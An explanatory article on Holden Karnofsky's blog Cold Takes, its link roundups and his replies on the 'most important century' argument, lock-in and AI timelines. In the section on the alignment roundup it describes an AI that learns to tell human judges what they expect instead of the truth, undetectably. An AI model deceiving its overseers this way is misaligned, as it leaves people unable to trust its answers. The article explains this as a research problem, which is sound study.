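# Link roundups and replies to readers on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes

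## What were the link roundups and reader replies, and when did they appear?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of two organisations in philanthropy, started the blog Cold Takes in July 2021. Its central series of essays argues that advanced artificial intelligence could make this century the most important in human history. Karnofsky also published shorter posts, including roundups of links he liked and replies to readers and critics. The roundups and replies appeared from late July 2021 to mid-February 2022.

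Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes larger risks and had become a major funder of AI safety work. He was running Open Philanthropy when Cold Takes began. Another blog, Astral Codex Ten, introduced him as Open Philanthropy's CEO on 23 July 2021, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, an index of that blog's mentions of him. He later became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. He worked there on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century*, a podcast episode from August 2025. Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* page is out of date and still gives the Carnegie post. Karnofsky had a connection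 to Anthropic before he worked there. He disclosed in *AI alignment research links*, a roundup from January 2022, that his wife Daniela had co-founded the company. He also sat on the board of the Alignment Research Center, whose work he recommended in the same post.

The blog's name, Cold Takes, is a joke about hot takes. Karnofsky wrote most posts at least a month, and sometimes much longer, before publishing them, and tried to pick topics that would hold up over that time. *First Post* (2021) lists his likely themes: the next 10,000 years and more, long-run trends in history, how to decide what to believe, and the ethics of giving and career choice. The last item is links he felt like sharing, "often quite old".

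### The argument behind the replies

Most of the reply posts defend or repair the "most important century" series, so they make little sense without it. The argument, which Karnofsky condensed in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, is roughly as follows.

1. Technology could eventually make the world deeply unfamiliar. Karnofsky's main example is digital people: hypothetical computer simulations of people, detailed enough to think and act as the originals would. They could copy themselves, run at different speeds and live in virtual environments, and a civilization of them could spread through the galaxy.
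2. Such a civilization could be extremely stable. Lock-in is his term for key features of a society, such as who rules, becoming fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. One way to get there is a virtual environment that resets itself whenever the society inside starts to change in a way its designers did not want.
3. All this could come soon. For most of economic history, he argues, more resources meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more resources. In his toy example there are eight ideas, each of which raises the food supply by half, so that 8 units of food become 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205. That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to produce richer people instead of more people. PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) is his name for AI that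 could restart it, with AI systems supplying the ideas.
4. AI of this sort will more likely than not arrive this century. The broader term is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring the world into a new, qualitatively different future. Karnofsky put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.
5. Humanity is not ready. Karnofsky did not ask readers to rush into action. He asked them to take whatever steps looked robustly good and to put themselves in a position to do more later.

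Karnofsky knew this sounded wild, but he replied that every view of humanity's future is wild. He argued that even if people take 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, those alive today still live in the very short period just before it fills up.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* distinguishes two senses of "most important." In the first, this century is the last good chance for humans as they now are to shape the handover to whatever comes after them, whether digital people or AI systems with aims of their own. He gave this at least a 50% chance if something like PASTA arrives this century. In the second, this century fixes the values of a civilization that fills the galaxy for billions of years, which would make it the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He gave this at least a 25% chance, on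 the same condition. Multiplying by his two-thirds probability of transformative AI lowers the figures to about one in three and one in six, though he meant them as rough indications.

Karnofsky also said that he had chosen the phrase mainly as a wake-up call. He would still count the series as importantly right if the general picture held but the label turned out to be wrong, say because something even more remarkable happens in 5 billion years. That seems fair for a slogan, but it means that objecting only to the superlative does little to weaken his case, and that the objections worth his time were to the argument's underlying steps. One of his two stated reasons for publishing was to "gain more opportunities to be criticized and change my mind".

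### The posts and their dates

Karnofsky named the roundups on 11 August 2021 in *Give Sports a Chance*. He warned that the AI essays were about to get drier and said he would try to make some of the other posts lighter with "Cold Links", links he liked a lot that were "so old you can't believe I'm posting them now". He asked readers to let him know if they ended up hating the idea. Much of the early material was about sport. *Cold Links: Useful*, posted on 2 September, gave practical tips, but Karnofsky promised that this would not happen often because he wanted 99% of the blog to be about the past 100 to 10,000 years and the far future.

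Karnofsky used the "Cold Links" label for four months, ending with *Cold Links: misc* on 17 December 2021. He continued the roundups under other titles until *Misc thematic links* on 18 February 2022. He was inconsistent about the name, titling the 14 January 2022 post "Assorted cold-ish links" but calling it "Jan. 14 Cold Links" when he opened a space for comments on it.

Karnofsky replied to readers in one FAQ, several follow-up posts on single weak points, and one post with "Reader reactions" in its title, but never in a regular question-and-answer column. The FAQ is slightly unusual because he published it on the same day as the essay on digital people that it accompanies. Its questions presumably came from people who had read drafts, or from his own guesses about what readers would ask.

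The Cold Takes archive gives the day and month of each post but not the year. The order of the posts shows the year, and the dated comment thread described below confirms it for many posts from November 2021 onward. Reading times, in minutes, are the blog's own estimates.

| Date | Post | Kind | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2021 | Digital People FAQ | Reply | 23 |
| 11 August 2021 | Give Sports a Chance | Roundup | 4 |
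| 12 August 2021 | A few quick links re: COVID-19/Delta | Roundup | 3 |
| 19 August 2021 | Cold Links: heartwarming sports stuff | Roundup | 3 |
| 27 August 2021 | More on "multiple world-size economies per atom" | Reply | 8 |
| 2 September 2021 | Cold Links: Useful | Roundup | 3 |
| 9 September 2021 | One Cold Link: "The Past and Future of Economic Growth" | Roundup (a single link) | 6 |
| 24 September 2021 | Cold Links: assorted fun basketball stuff | Roundup | 1 |
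| 15 October 2021 | Cold Links: assorted sports longreads | Roundup | 2 |
| 28 October 2021 | Weak point in "most important century": full automation | Reply | 4 |
| 29 October 2021 | Cold Links: nonfiction yarns | Roundup | 2 |
| 11 November 2021 | Weak point in "most important century": lock-in | Reply | 11 |
| 18 November 2021 | "Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines | Reply | 13 |
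| 17 December 2021 | Cold Links: misc | Roundup | 3 |
| 23 December 2021 | Utopia links | Roundup | 4 |
| 5 January 2022 | AI alignment research links | Roundup | 8 |
| 14 January 2022 | Assorted cold-ish links | Roundup | 4 |
| 25 January 2022 | Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven" | Reply | 12 |
| 18 February 2022 | Misc thematic links | Roundup | 7 |

In total, Cold Takes published thirteen roundups and six replies among about eighty posts up to the end of February 2022. The roundups are short, taking fifty minutes to read in all, compared with seventy-one for the replies. It is not always clear which posts count as roundups. For instance, "Medium Lights" (8 September 2021) appears among the link posts on the blog's sports page, but its title does not mention links.

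The two kinds of post also overlapped. Much of *Utopia links* came from readers' suggestions, and the February roundup includes Karnofsky's answer to people who had objected to an earlier post about the Beach Boys. Karnofsky did not tweet, so he answered tweets on a separate page, which the December roundup linked to. He compared the effect to delivering a comeback by fax six years late. The people he answered there included the journalist Ezra Klein and Will Buckner, a critic of his post on gender relations before agriculture.

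### The comment thread

On 3 November 2021 Karnofsky opened a thread on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, titled *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* (Karnofsky, 2021). He had not been copying his shorter posts to the forum, so their readers had nowhere to comment. He left one placeholder comment in the thread for each post, and readers replied underneath.

Karnofsky answered comments in batches. Ten of his replies are timestamped within the same twenty minutes on 3 January 2022, and some of those answer comments that were nearly two months old. He posted several more on 18 January and three on 31 March, after the last roundup.

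Very little of the thread is about AI. Nobody commented under the placeholder for the alignment roundup, and the November posts on lock-in and biological anchors have no placeholder. Readers instead discussed Beethoven, the Beach Boys, hunter-gatherers, utopias and death. The exchange about death shows how Karnofsky handled an objection when someone pressed it.

In "What counts as death?" (28 December 2021), Karnofsky had proposed thinking of a person as disappearing at every moment and being replaced by a near-identical successor. On that view, nothing important is lost if someone vanishes and an exact copy is made at the same moment. A reader posting as WS Campbell objected that nobody can be to blame for something done before they existed, so Karnofsky's view would absurdly make him innocent of a murder he committed a second ago. Karnofsky rejected the premise. He wrote that holding someone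 responsible means that society should treat them as responsible because doing so gets good results, and that this works perfectly well across successive selves. Campbell replied that whether someone is to blame and whether to punish them seem to be separate questions.

Karnofsky's second answer was better because it did not depend on his theory of responsibility. He said that two selves can be the same person in one sense and different people in another, and that blame can depend on the first sense while the fear of death depends on the second. He accepted that a copy would then inherit the blame for whatever the original did before the copying. This answer meets the objection about blame, but it does not show that his view of death is right. Another reader, Martin Trouilloud, still insisted that being vaporised and replaced would be the end of him.

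### Appendices to the series

Karnofsky gathered the essays into a single PDF, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, with seven pieces as appendices on pages 170 to 207. Four are reply posts from the table: the two on weak points, the one on biological anchors and the one on economies per atom. Two more, on the meaning of "most important century" and on historical economic growth, are supplements that do not appear in the blog's archive and so have no date there. The seventh, "Why talk about 10,000 years from now?" (5 August 2021), describes an attitude of the blog.

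The FAQ, by contrast, went into the body of the book, between the opening and the final section of the essay on digital people. Someone reading straight through therefore sees its answers as part of the argument. The pieces on full automation and lock-in, where Karnofsky admits that he could have done more, come after the last chapter, though he added links to the lock-in piece in the first essay.

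### Why the short posts stopped

Karnofsky explained why he was slowing down, but not why he dropped the links. His *Programming note* of 9 March 2022 says that he had used up much of his backlog and wanted to work on some hard questions about how to make the best of the most important century. He expected that he would soon post a reader survey, advice on working on "wicked problems" and another dialogue or two on ethics. His *Cold Takes reader survey* followed on 18 March. It asked what people wanted more and less of, and warned that he would generally write what he felt like writing anyway. Neither post mentions the roundups. The shrinking backlog may well explain their end, since old links are what a backlog holds.

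The blog itself continued at a slower pace. Its posts from early 2023 are essays on the risks of AI and what companies, governments and individuals might do about them, which is also how the guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes presents them. After February 2023, Karnofsky posted nothing until January 2024, when he published a post about job openings. In the extract from it on ooh.directory's *Cold Takes* page, he told readers that he was no longer prioritising the blog.

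## What do the link roundups show about Karnofsky's reading?

A typical roundup item is a link followed by a sentence or two of comment from Karnofsky, often simple praise or a joke. When a headline made a surprising factual claim, though, he sometimes checked it against the source.

The clearest case is in *Cold Links: misc*, where Karnofsky checked a Daily Mail story against the study behind it (he put the word "paper" in quotation marks). The Daily Mail had reported that married couples who met online were six times more likely to divorce in their first three years than couples who met through family or friends. Karnofsky found that the ten-year divorce rates were similar, and that the online couples who divorced tended to do it sooner.

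Couples who meet online can have a higher divorce rate in the early years and the same rate over a longer period. In an invented example, 6 in 100 online couples divorce within three years, six times the rate of other couples, but 20 in 100 of each group have divorced after ten. The study also suggested that online dating was mainly replacing bars and other casual meeting places, rather than introductions by family and friends, which were the comparison in the headline.

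Karnofsky had many questions about the study's rigour, based on its format and source, but he thought it looked more encouraging than discouraging. However, his doubts apply to the reassuring ten-year figures as much as to the alarming three-year ones. The check shows that the headline was misleading, but it probably doesn't show much about online dating.

Karnofsky checked other links less thoroughly. In the same post he linked to a tweet with four charts in which official forecasts seem to have missed repeatedly in the same direction. He wished it were better sourced, but added that two of the charts, on the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency, roughly matched what he would have guessed. That is weak support, since people are least likely to question a chart that fits what they already believe. He barely checked the stories he linked for fun, and said so. He wrote of one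 Reddit story that it "might not be true, but good either way".

### Mostly sport

Eight of the thirteen roundups belong to the Cold Links series, and only two of those eight mention AI. It is one item in a roundup of mixed subjects, and one possible source of future growth in a roundup on economic growth. Four others are about sport, which takes up ten of the series' twenty-four minutes of reading time. The remaining two cover practical advice and true stories.

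Karnofsky expected his readers to hate sports content. In *Give Sports a Chance*, he defended it partly because sport lets people watch others be extraordinarily intense about something. He thought obsession was a key ingredient in almost every remarkable accomplishment. His favourite example was the basketball player Michael Jordan's Hall of Fame speech, in which Jordan was still settling scores from decades before. Jordan had even invited the player picked ahead of him for a high-school team, to make clear that the choice had been a mistake. Karnofsky later recommended a New York Times article on Robic, an ultra-endurance cyclist who hallucinated bears, wolves and aliens by the end of week-long races.

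Karnofsky's other argument for sport, which has more to do with the rest of the blog, was that it could serve social science as the laboratory serves natural science. Sports statistics offer large samples and stable conditions, and everything is on video, so outsiders can often judge an analysis for themselves. He thought academic analysis of sport was often terrible and that several non-academic websites did it well. He likewise did not trust the claim about divorce just because it came from a study.

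The advice in *Cold Links: Useful* ranges from hotel wifi to recognising a drowning child. Karnofsky linked to a FiveThirtyEight article about a review of randomised diet studies, which found an average weight loss of about 15 pounds after a year, with very similar results across diets. He thought this fit his view that any diet a person can stick to will probably help, because it differs from eating whatever they feel like. He warned that the true stories in *Cold Links: nonfiction yarns* usually had no broader lesson, but he was moved by a two-hour video in which a former Christian explains how he became an atheist, and praised it as an honest and thorough account of someone changing their mind.

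The mixed post also linked to his belated replies to tweets. Ezra Klein had responded to Karnofsky's post "Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny", which uses a boat as a metaphor for five conflicting views of how to help the world. Karnofsky called Klein's thoughts interesting and replied briefly. Someone else, with about a million followers, liked the post because it reminded him of how pirates governed their ships, which was not quite what Karnofsky had intended.

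### Utopias

The sport links share a theme with *Utopia links*, the roundup that followed his posts on why descriptions of ideal societies tend to be unappealing. Readers had asked for fiction that shows what a utopia might feel like. Karnofsky suggested ordinary television shows about people competing or performing, such as Ted Lasso, Glee and The Great British Baking Show. Their characters have plenty of conflict, but little of it is over violence or material scarcity. Similarly, he had liked sport because people care deeply about something that does not matter in itself.

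This partly answers another piece he linked, from the blog Overcoming Bias, which argues that people praise peace and fraternity when they talk about an ideal world but really crave fights that let them rise above others. If so, a utopia without conflict would attract hardly anyone. A world full of baking contests might do better, though it would still have losers, and winning at baking may not satisfy people who want status at others' expense. Karnofsky called the piece very interesting but did not try to answer it. He also admitted that seeing any of his television examples as a utopia took "some mental gymnastics". He found it harder to match his more radical version of utopia, which has less conflict. The best example he could offer was Brooklyn Nine-Nine, a police comedy with notoriously nice characters.

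Readers' suggestions included *Chaser 6*, a story by Alicorn in which everyone is a digital person. Each character can run several copies at once, often fixed in a mood that suits a task such as gardening or studying, and all the copies share their memories. Karnofsky enjoyed it and expected some readers to see a utopia and others a dystopia. This is a difficulty for his larger argument, because readers who agree that a future of digital people is possible may still disagree about whether to want it.

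### A book he decided not to read

Several readers urged Karnofsky to review *The Dawn of Everything*, a history of humanity by David Graeber and David Wengrow that bears directly on his posts about prehistoric life. In *Book non-review*, he explained why he had decided not to read it. He had read the first chapter and three reviews, looking for claims that would change his mind about something important and seemed likely to be well supported, and had found none.

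Graeber and Wengrow wrote that settlers in colonial America who had lived among Indigenous people as captives or adoptees almost always chose to stay, while Indigenous people taken into European societies almost always left. If true, this would be striking evidence about which kind of society people prefer. But Daniel Immerwahr, reviewing their book in The Nation, wrote that their only scholarly source was a 1977 dissertation that argues the opposite. According to the dissertation, captives of all backgrounds reacted in much the same way, with young children generally assimilating and older captives generally not.

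Karnofsky quoted this from the review and did not report looking at the dissertation himself, so the check is weaker than the one he made on the Daily Mail story. It is a decent reason to spend his time on something else, though it would be a poor basis for judging more than 500 pages. He invited readers to point him to specific parts worth engaging with. He also agreed that people should not be too confident about the distant past or rule out any form of social organisation in future, which he took to be the book's main ideas. His own reading had left him expecting most claims about prehistory to end in a "maybe, who knows".

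A month later, Karnofsky linked to two writers who had reached conclusions similar to his own about life before industry, the economic historian Brad DeLong and the journalist Matt Yglesias. In DeLong's view, people lived less well before farming than they do now, but the arrival of farming made life worse still for millennia. Karnofsky noted where he and DeLong differed. DeLong puts hunter-gatherers' death rates very high, based on an analysis of population dynamics that Karnofsky had not examined. He also gives greater heights for hunter-gatherers than Karnofsky does, without citing a source.

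### Forecasting and growth

Karnofsky's case about AI depends on predictions decades ahead, so his view of forecasting matters. The blog had a post on the subject in its second week, titled "Track records for those who have made lots of predictions". By February 2022 he was excited about professional forecasters who estimate the probabilities of future events. Yet in *Misc thematic links* he shared an observation from one of them, Michael Story, who had spent years forecasting and answered more than a thousand questions. Story found it surprisingly hard to name a forecast that had changed what anyone did and brought them a meaningful benefit. Karnofsky said he had no evidence to contradict this.

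Story's complaint is about the usefulness of forecasts, not their accuracy. Karnofsky took up accuracy that June in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Earlier attempts had mostly shown how hard it is to judge futurists' records, so he worked with Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research on a simpler one, which looked at predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought seriously about developments somewhat like AI and who weren't famous for having been right.

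He was also willing to publicise his own misses. The February roundup links to a study implying that the Omicron boosters he had called for would not have helped even if they had arrived in time. He still thought trying had been right given what people knew then, and added that the question remained open.

Karnofsky devoted a whole post, *One Cold Link*, to explaining a paper on economic growth by the economist Charles I. Jones, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Jones uses semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas raise everyone's income but get harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, so population growth determines how fast living standards rise.

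US income per person has grown at about 2% a year, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to a growing population. He attributes the rest to more education, better use of talent and a larger share of people doing research. None of these can rise forever; for example, no more than 100% of people can have a given level of schooling. Once they stop rising, growth falls to 0.3% a year, and incomes take about 230 years to double instead of about 35. If the population shrinks, living standards eventually stop rising.

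Jones also sees two ways growth could pick up. One is to recruit people who have had little chance to become researchers. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research, and women made up less than 12% of US inventors even in 2016. The other is automation. In one model Jones discusses, growth speeds up as machines take over a larger share of the tasks involved in producing ideas. If that share reaches the rate at which ideas are getting harder to find, growth accelerates without limit, which is called a singularity.

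This is close to the feedback loop at the centre of Karnofsky's own argument. He ended the quotation about the singularity just before Jones's caveats, though he told readers that caveats followed. He also stressed that none of this was settled science. The claims follow from what he believed were the leading simple models of growth, and they made good sense to him. Even if the models are right, they support only the conditional claim that AI would speed up growth if it could do research. He needed different evidence to estimate when such AI might arrive.

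### AI

*AI alignment research links* is the only roundup wholly about AI. In it, Karnofsky responds to a question he often got about what people are actually doing to reduce the risk. He picked three pieces of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. One came from the Alignment Research Center and two from Anthropic, and he had personal ties to both organisations, as described earlier. Karnofsky said that he had read the papers partly because of those ties and that readers should not take the post as a survey. It is better evidence of what people close to him were doing than of the state of the field in January 2022.

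The Alignment Research Center's paper, on "eliciting latent knowledge", is about how to train an AI to tell the truth when it could easily fool people. If humans train an AI by asking it questions and rewarding the answers they judge correct, it might learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to give whatever answer a human judge would give. As long as the judges understand everything that is going on, the answers will be the same either way, so no test can show which the AI has learned. The answers differ only when the AI is dealing with things that humans cannot follow, which is when truthful answers matter most. Karnofsky was unsure how much this problem would matter in practice, but it worried him because experiments could easily miss it.

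He also had a more general doubt about theoretical work of this kind. Researchers had no reliable way to tell whether an insight was important, so they could spend years on what he called "fake progress". To address this, the center treated an idea as a failure if anyone could think of any way for it to go wrong. One side proposed training methods and the other looked for counterexamples, so bad ideas were rejected quickly. This gave researchers frequent feedback but only partly met his concern, because they still couldn't tell whether the worst case they were guarding against would ever come up.

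The first Anthropic paper was experimental. Earlier research had found that larger language models could be less truthful than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at reproducing common misconceptions. Anthropic's researchers saw the same effect, but it disappeared when they placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the questions. The speakers in these conversations were helpful, honest and harmless, and the model's answers followed their example. Karnofsky found this interesting but described the work as very early-stage.

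He was keener on the second, *Transformer Circuits*, which he compared to neuroscience on a digital brain. The researchers traced the calculations behind particular behaviours in a simplified language model. To predict the next word, for example, the model finds earlier appearances of the current word and checks what came after them. The researchers could follow this process inside the model, even if anyone might have guessed it. Karnofsky considered the series some of the most important work then under way in AI. If researchers could do the same for larger systems, they could examine a model without relying on its answers.

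The same problem comes up in a story he linked in February 2022, which describes 2026 as its author expected it to be. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots and some treat them as friends, which has come true. The chatbots learn to describe their feelings in whatever way their training rewards, so nobody can tell from the descriptions whether the chatbots have any feelings. Karnofsky quoted this passage at length as his favourite part.

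The roundups contain very little about what governments should do. *Cold Links: misc* quotes Yglesias, who found the AI situation bleak but did not write columns about it because the smart people he knew who worried about it had few workable policies to suggest. He said pandemics already had a good plan, which he called "the smart PDF", and the job was to push Congress to adopt it. AI had no such plan, partly because the international side of the problem was so hard. Karnofsky conceded the point but thought it important to know that Yglesias took the risk seriously. Karnofsky returned to the subject in February 2023 in the Cold Takes post "How major governments can help with the most important century".

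## How did Karnofsky answer objections to his case about advanced AI?

In the autumn of 2021, after readers responded to the "most important century" series, Karnofsky wrote two posts on what he considered its weakest points. A week after the second, he published a third post defending how he had estimated when transformative AI would arrive. He conceded a good deal in all three.

### Full automation

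*Weak point in "most important century": full automation* covers the point that worried Karnofsky most. The series assumes that AI could do everything that scientific and technological progress requires. If AI could do only 99% of it, the remaining 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might propose experiments that it cannot run, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator's approval.

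How much the remaining tasks would hold things back depends on how long they take. If AI instantly did all but one day's work on a hypothetical 100-day project, the project would go 100 times faster, which would be plenty for Karnofsky's argument. If a 30-day wait for test results remained, the project would go only about 3.3 times faster, however capable the AI was. So the objection is serious where the remaining work is slow, as real experiments often are.

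The same doubt applies to the expert forecasts Karnofsky had cited. The experts predicted when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If they meant this literally, such machines should be enough to cause an explosion in productivity. But they may have been picturing slightly less capable machines, or ones that people would not trust with some key tasks, and those could have far smaller effects.

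Karnofsky thought all this was about right, but he answered that extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant. Each would help produce more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively. That could give dangerous resources to AI with aims of its own. It could also lead to digital people, if AI also found a way to speed up neuroscience.

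This shortens the list of activities, but the remaining ones are hard. Three weeks earlier, in a post on technological unemployment, Karnofsky had suggested that AI able to transform science might arrive before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable, partly because transforming science might not require matching people at some kinds of motor control. Mining and manufacturing need a lot of motor control. A person or robot also has to build and test each new solar panel, so the original objection still applies to every item on the list.

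Karnofsky admitted he had not convincingly shown that AI could avoid such bottlenecks, and hoped someone would look into the question more thoroughly than he had. He still expected to be right, partly because of the short list and partly because of many conversations in which he had judged how well informed people were and how much sense they made. Readers cannot check such judgements, and he acknowledged that a detailed account of what AI could automate would be more reliable.

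There is now some evidence from software development, which needs no laboratory. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood, 2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that suggest code as a developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers using AI made only 30% more releases. The researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, so it is probably fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% than with the 180%.

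That is still a large gap, which the researchers attribute to human steps that had not changed. This closely resembles the bottleneck in the objection, even though the field has few physical obstacles. However, the study is about AI that helps people, and the researchers expect better AI to ease some of the later steps too. They also found a rise in new apps without a matching rise in downloads, which is a different kind of limit because faster programming does not give users more time to try apps.

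Mathematics has fewer steps to wait for. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems; 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A few years earlier, people had been mocking such models for failing to multiply numbers consistently, as djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

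A proof needs no experiment or regulatory approval, and a computer can often check it, but putting it to practical use can be harder. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. That process would still need people, unless they are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well, a possibility Aaronson also raised.

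The mathematics shows that AI can speed up research enormously when no slow steps hold it back, which is more than many sceptics would have accepted in 2021. But it provides little evidence about robots and solar panels. Karnofsky still seems right to have admitted that he had not made his case on this point.

### Lock-in

Karnofsky first argued for lock-in in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called that discussion "pretty hand-wavy". No in-depth technical report supported it, though he had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. He thought this weak point mattered less than the one about full automation, because it affected only the larger of his two claims about the century, that it would fix the values of a galaxy.

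He first argued that many emperors and dictators must have wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, but none succeeded. Rulers die, and a lot changes when power passes to their children or allies. Generations die too, and the next one has different values. Digital people, however, need not age, and if they quickly filled the space available to them, there would be little room for newcomers.

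Governments have also never been able to watch everything that goes on, but whoever controlled the server running a virtual world could, and could copy themselves to help with enforcement. Bad weather and shortages would matter much less to people who need few resources. Finally, most governments today want to improve things, but Karnofsky expected improvement to tail off eventually, and some society might then decide to keep what it had. To preserve it for billions of years, that society could store several copies of anything important and use them to undo any change.

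The evidence on death is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. It also cites Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

One objection is that a government able to lock in its society might choose not to. Karnofsky replied that a society that refuses lock-in can always change its mind later, whereas one that wants it could make it permanent within a few years. His argument holds if the chance of lock-in stays roughly constant. If that chance were 1% per century, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of lock-in would be 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000. To avoid lock-in, a society would have to keep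 the chance close to zero permanently, which Finnveden and colleagues point out would already be a kind of stability.

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, objected that societies would still compete with each other. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson's point was that even a government with complete control at home could face attack from outside, and this could keep the world changing. Karnofsky agreed that technology did not seem especially likely to end this competition, but he could see three ways it might end.

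Whoever developed PASTA a few months before anyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and end up controlling the Earth. Alternatively, the major powers might foresee this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

He gave no probabilities for these, and it is hard to see how he could have. The head start also depends on research speeding up explosively, so it has the same weakness as the argument about automation. An agreement to divide the galaxy would need a way to stop any power that later grew stronger from breaking it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that rivals could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise.

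Karnofsky also responded by broadening his claim. He described three kinds of future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, military competition continues but has predictable results, because the hardest-working and most aggressive beings take over most of the galaxy. He thought Hanson's own vision was something like this, with a population that grows until everyone has to work almost constantly to survive. In the third, the future stays open, perhaps because people take deliberate steps to keep it that way. He argued that if this century determines which of the three happens, it could be the most important of all time even if the future stays open.

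That answer accommodates Hanson's objection, but it depends on the condition "if this century decides". If competition leads to the same hard-working galaxy whatever anyone does now, the outcome is predictable and nobody alive today could take much credit or blame for it. And if the contest stays undecided for another thousand years, a later century might matter more. Karnofsky said he was far from confident in his thinking here.

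The work by Finnveden and colleagues is much more thorough than his post. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and ask whether an institution could use it to pursue chosen values for millions of years or more. The institution could store its values as entire minds. When a new dilemma arose, it would start fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the situation, and compare their answers. Other AI systems would do the everyday work under supervision, with frequent tests and resets. If some line of thought kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could forbid it, even if that halted progress in philosophy.

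They are most confident that a civilization could last millions of years on Earth, since it could survive even if it stagnated completely. They think a stable society could probably last for trillions of years if it met no aliens. They are less sure that every source of drift in the AI systems' values would be noticed.

However, they mostly assume the answer to Hanson's objection. Their long-lasting institution already has uncontested military and economic power, or the backing of a large majority of the world's powers. They recognize that losing a war can end a regime, as it ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. They argue only that a world government or something like it would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one, and leave open how likely that is. Their work is also not independent of Karnofsky's, because Riedel wrote the notes he had relied on. It addresses the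 easier part of the dispute by making lock-in look technically plausible once competition has ended.

### When transformative AI would arrive

Karnofsky's dates rely heavily on Bio Anchors, a forecasting method that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy set out in 2020. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then projects when someone could afford that much. Nobody knows how much computation is needed, so Cotra took a weighted average of estimates based on several biological guides. These included the computing power of the human brain and, far more extreme, all the computation that animals' brains have performed during evolution. To estimate when the training would be affordable, she projected growth in spending, falls in the price of computing, and progress in algorithms, which lets developers do more with the same chips. Her median forecast was around 2050.

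The Bio Anchors method treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous trial-and-error training run, with computing power as the only real obstacle. Critics said that nobody would build AI this way, and Karnofsky agreed in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He expected a messier process in which narrow AI systems prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He contrasted Bio Anchors with climate models, which try to include every major factor and produce a best guess. Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year.

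Karnofsky thought Cotra's framework could still set rough limits. It projected that by 2060, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. They would also have had about 40 years to deal with other obstacles, roughly the time between the Apple IIe computer and his post. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics, he would take mild surprise to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with people predicting something so dramatic.

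He also gave the range of probabilities he could sympathise with. Outside it, he would have trouble seeing where someone was coming from.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Lowest he found reasonable | Highest he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 40–50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three | 80–90% |

Karnofsky gave several reasons for his upper limit for 2036. If the key tasks took a long time to attempt, there would not be enough computing power to train AI on them. Even with enough computing power, 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and he saw no particular reason to expect an entirely new approach to AI in that time.

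The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the opposite objection to Bio Anchors, that it leads people to expect AI too late. He argued that evolution, brains and engineers use computation so differently that you can't infer how much one needs from how much another needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI would arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. He also cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's roughly did.

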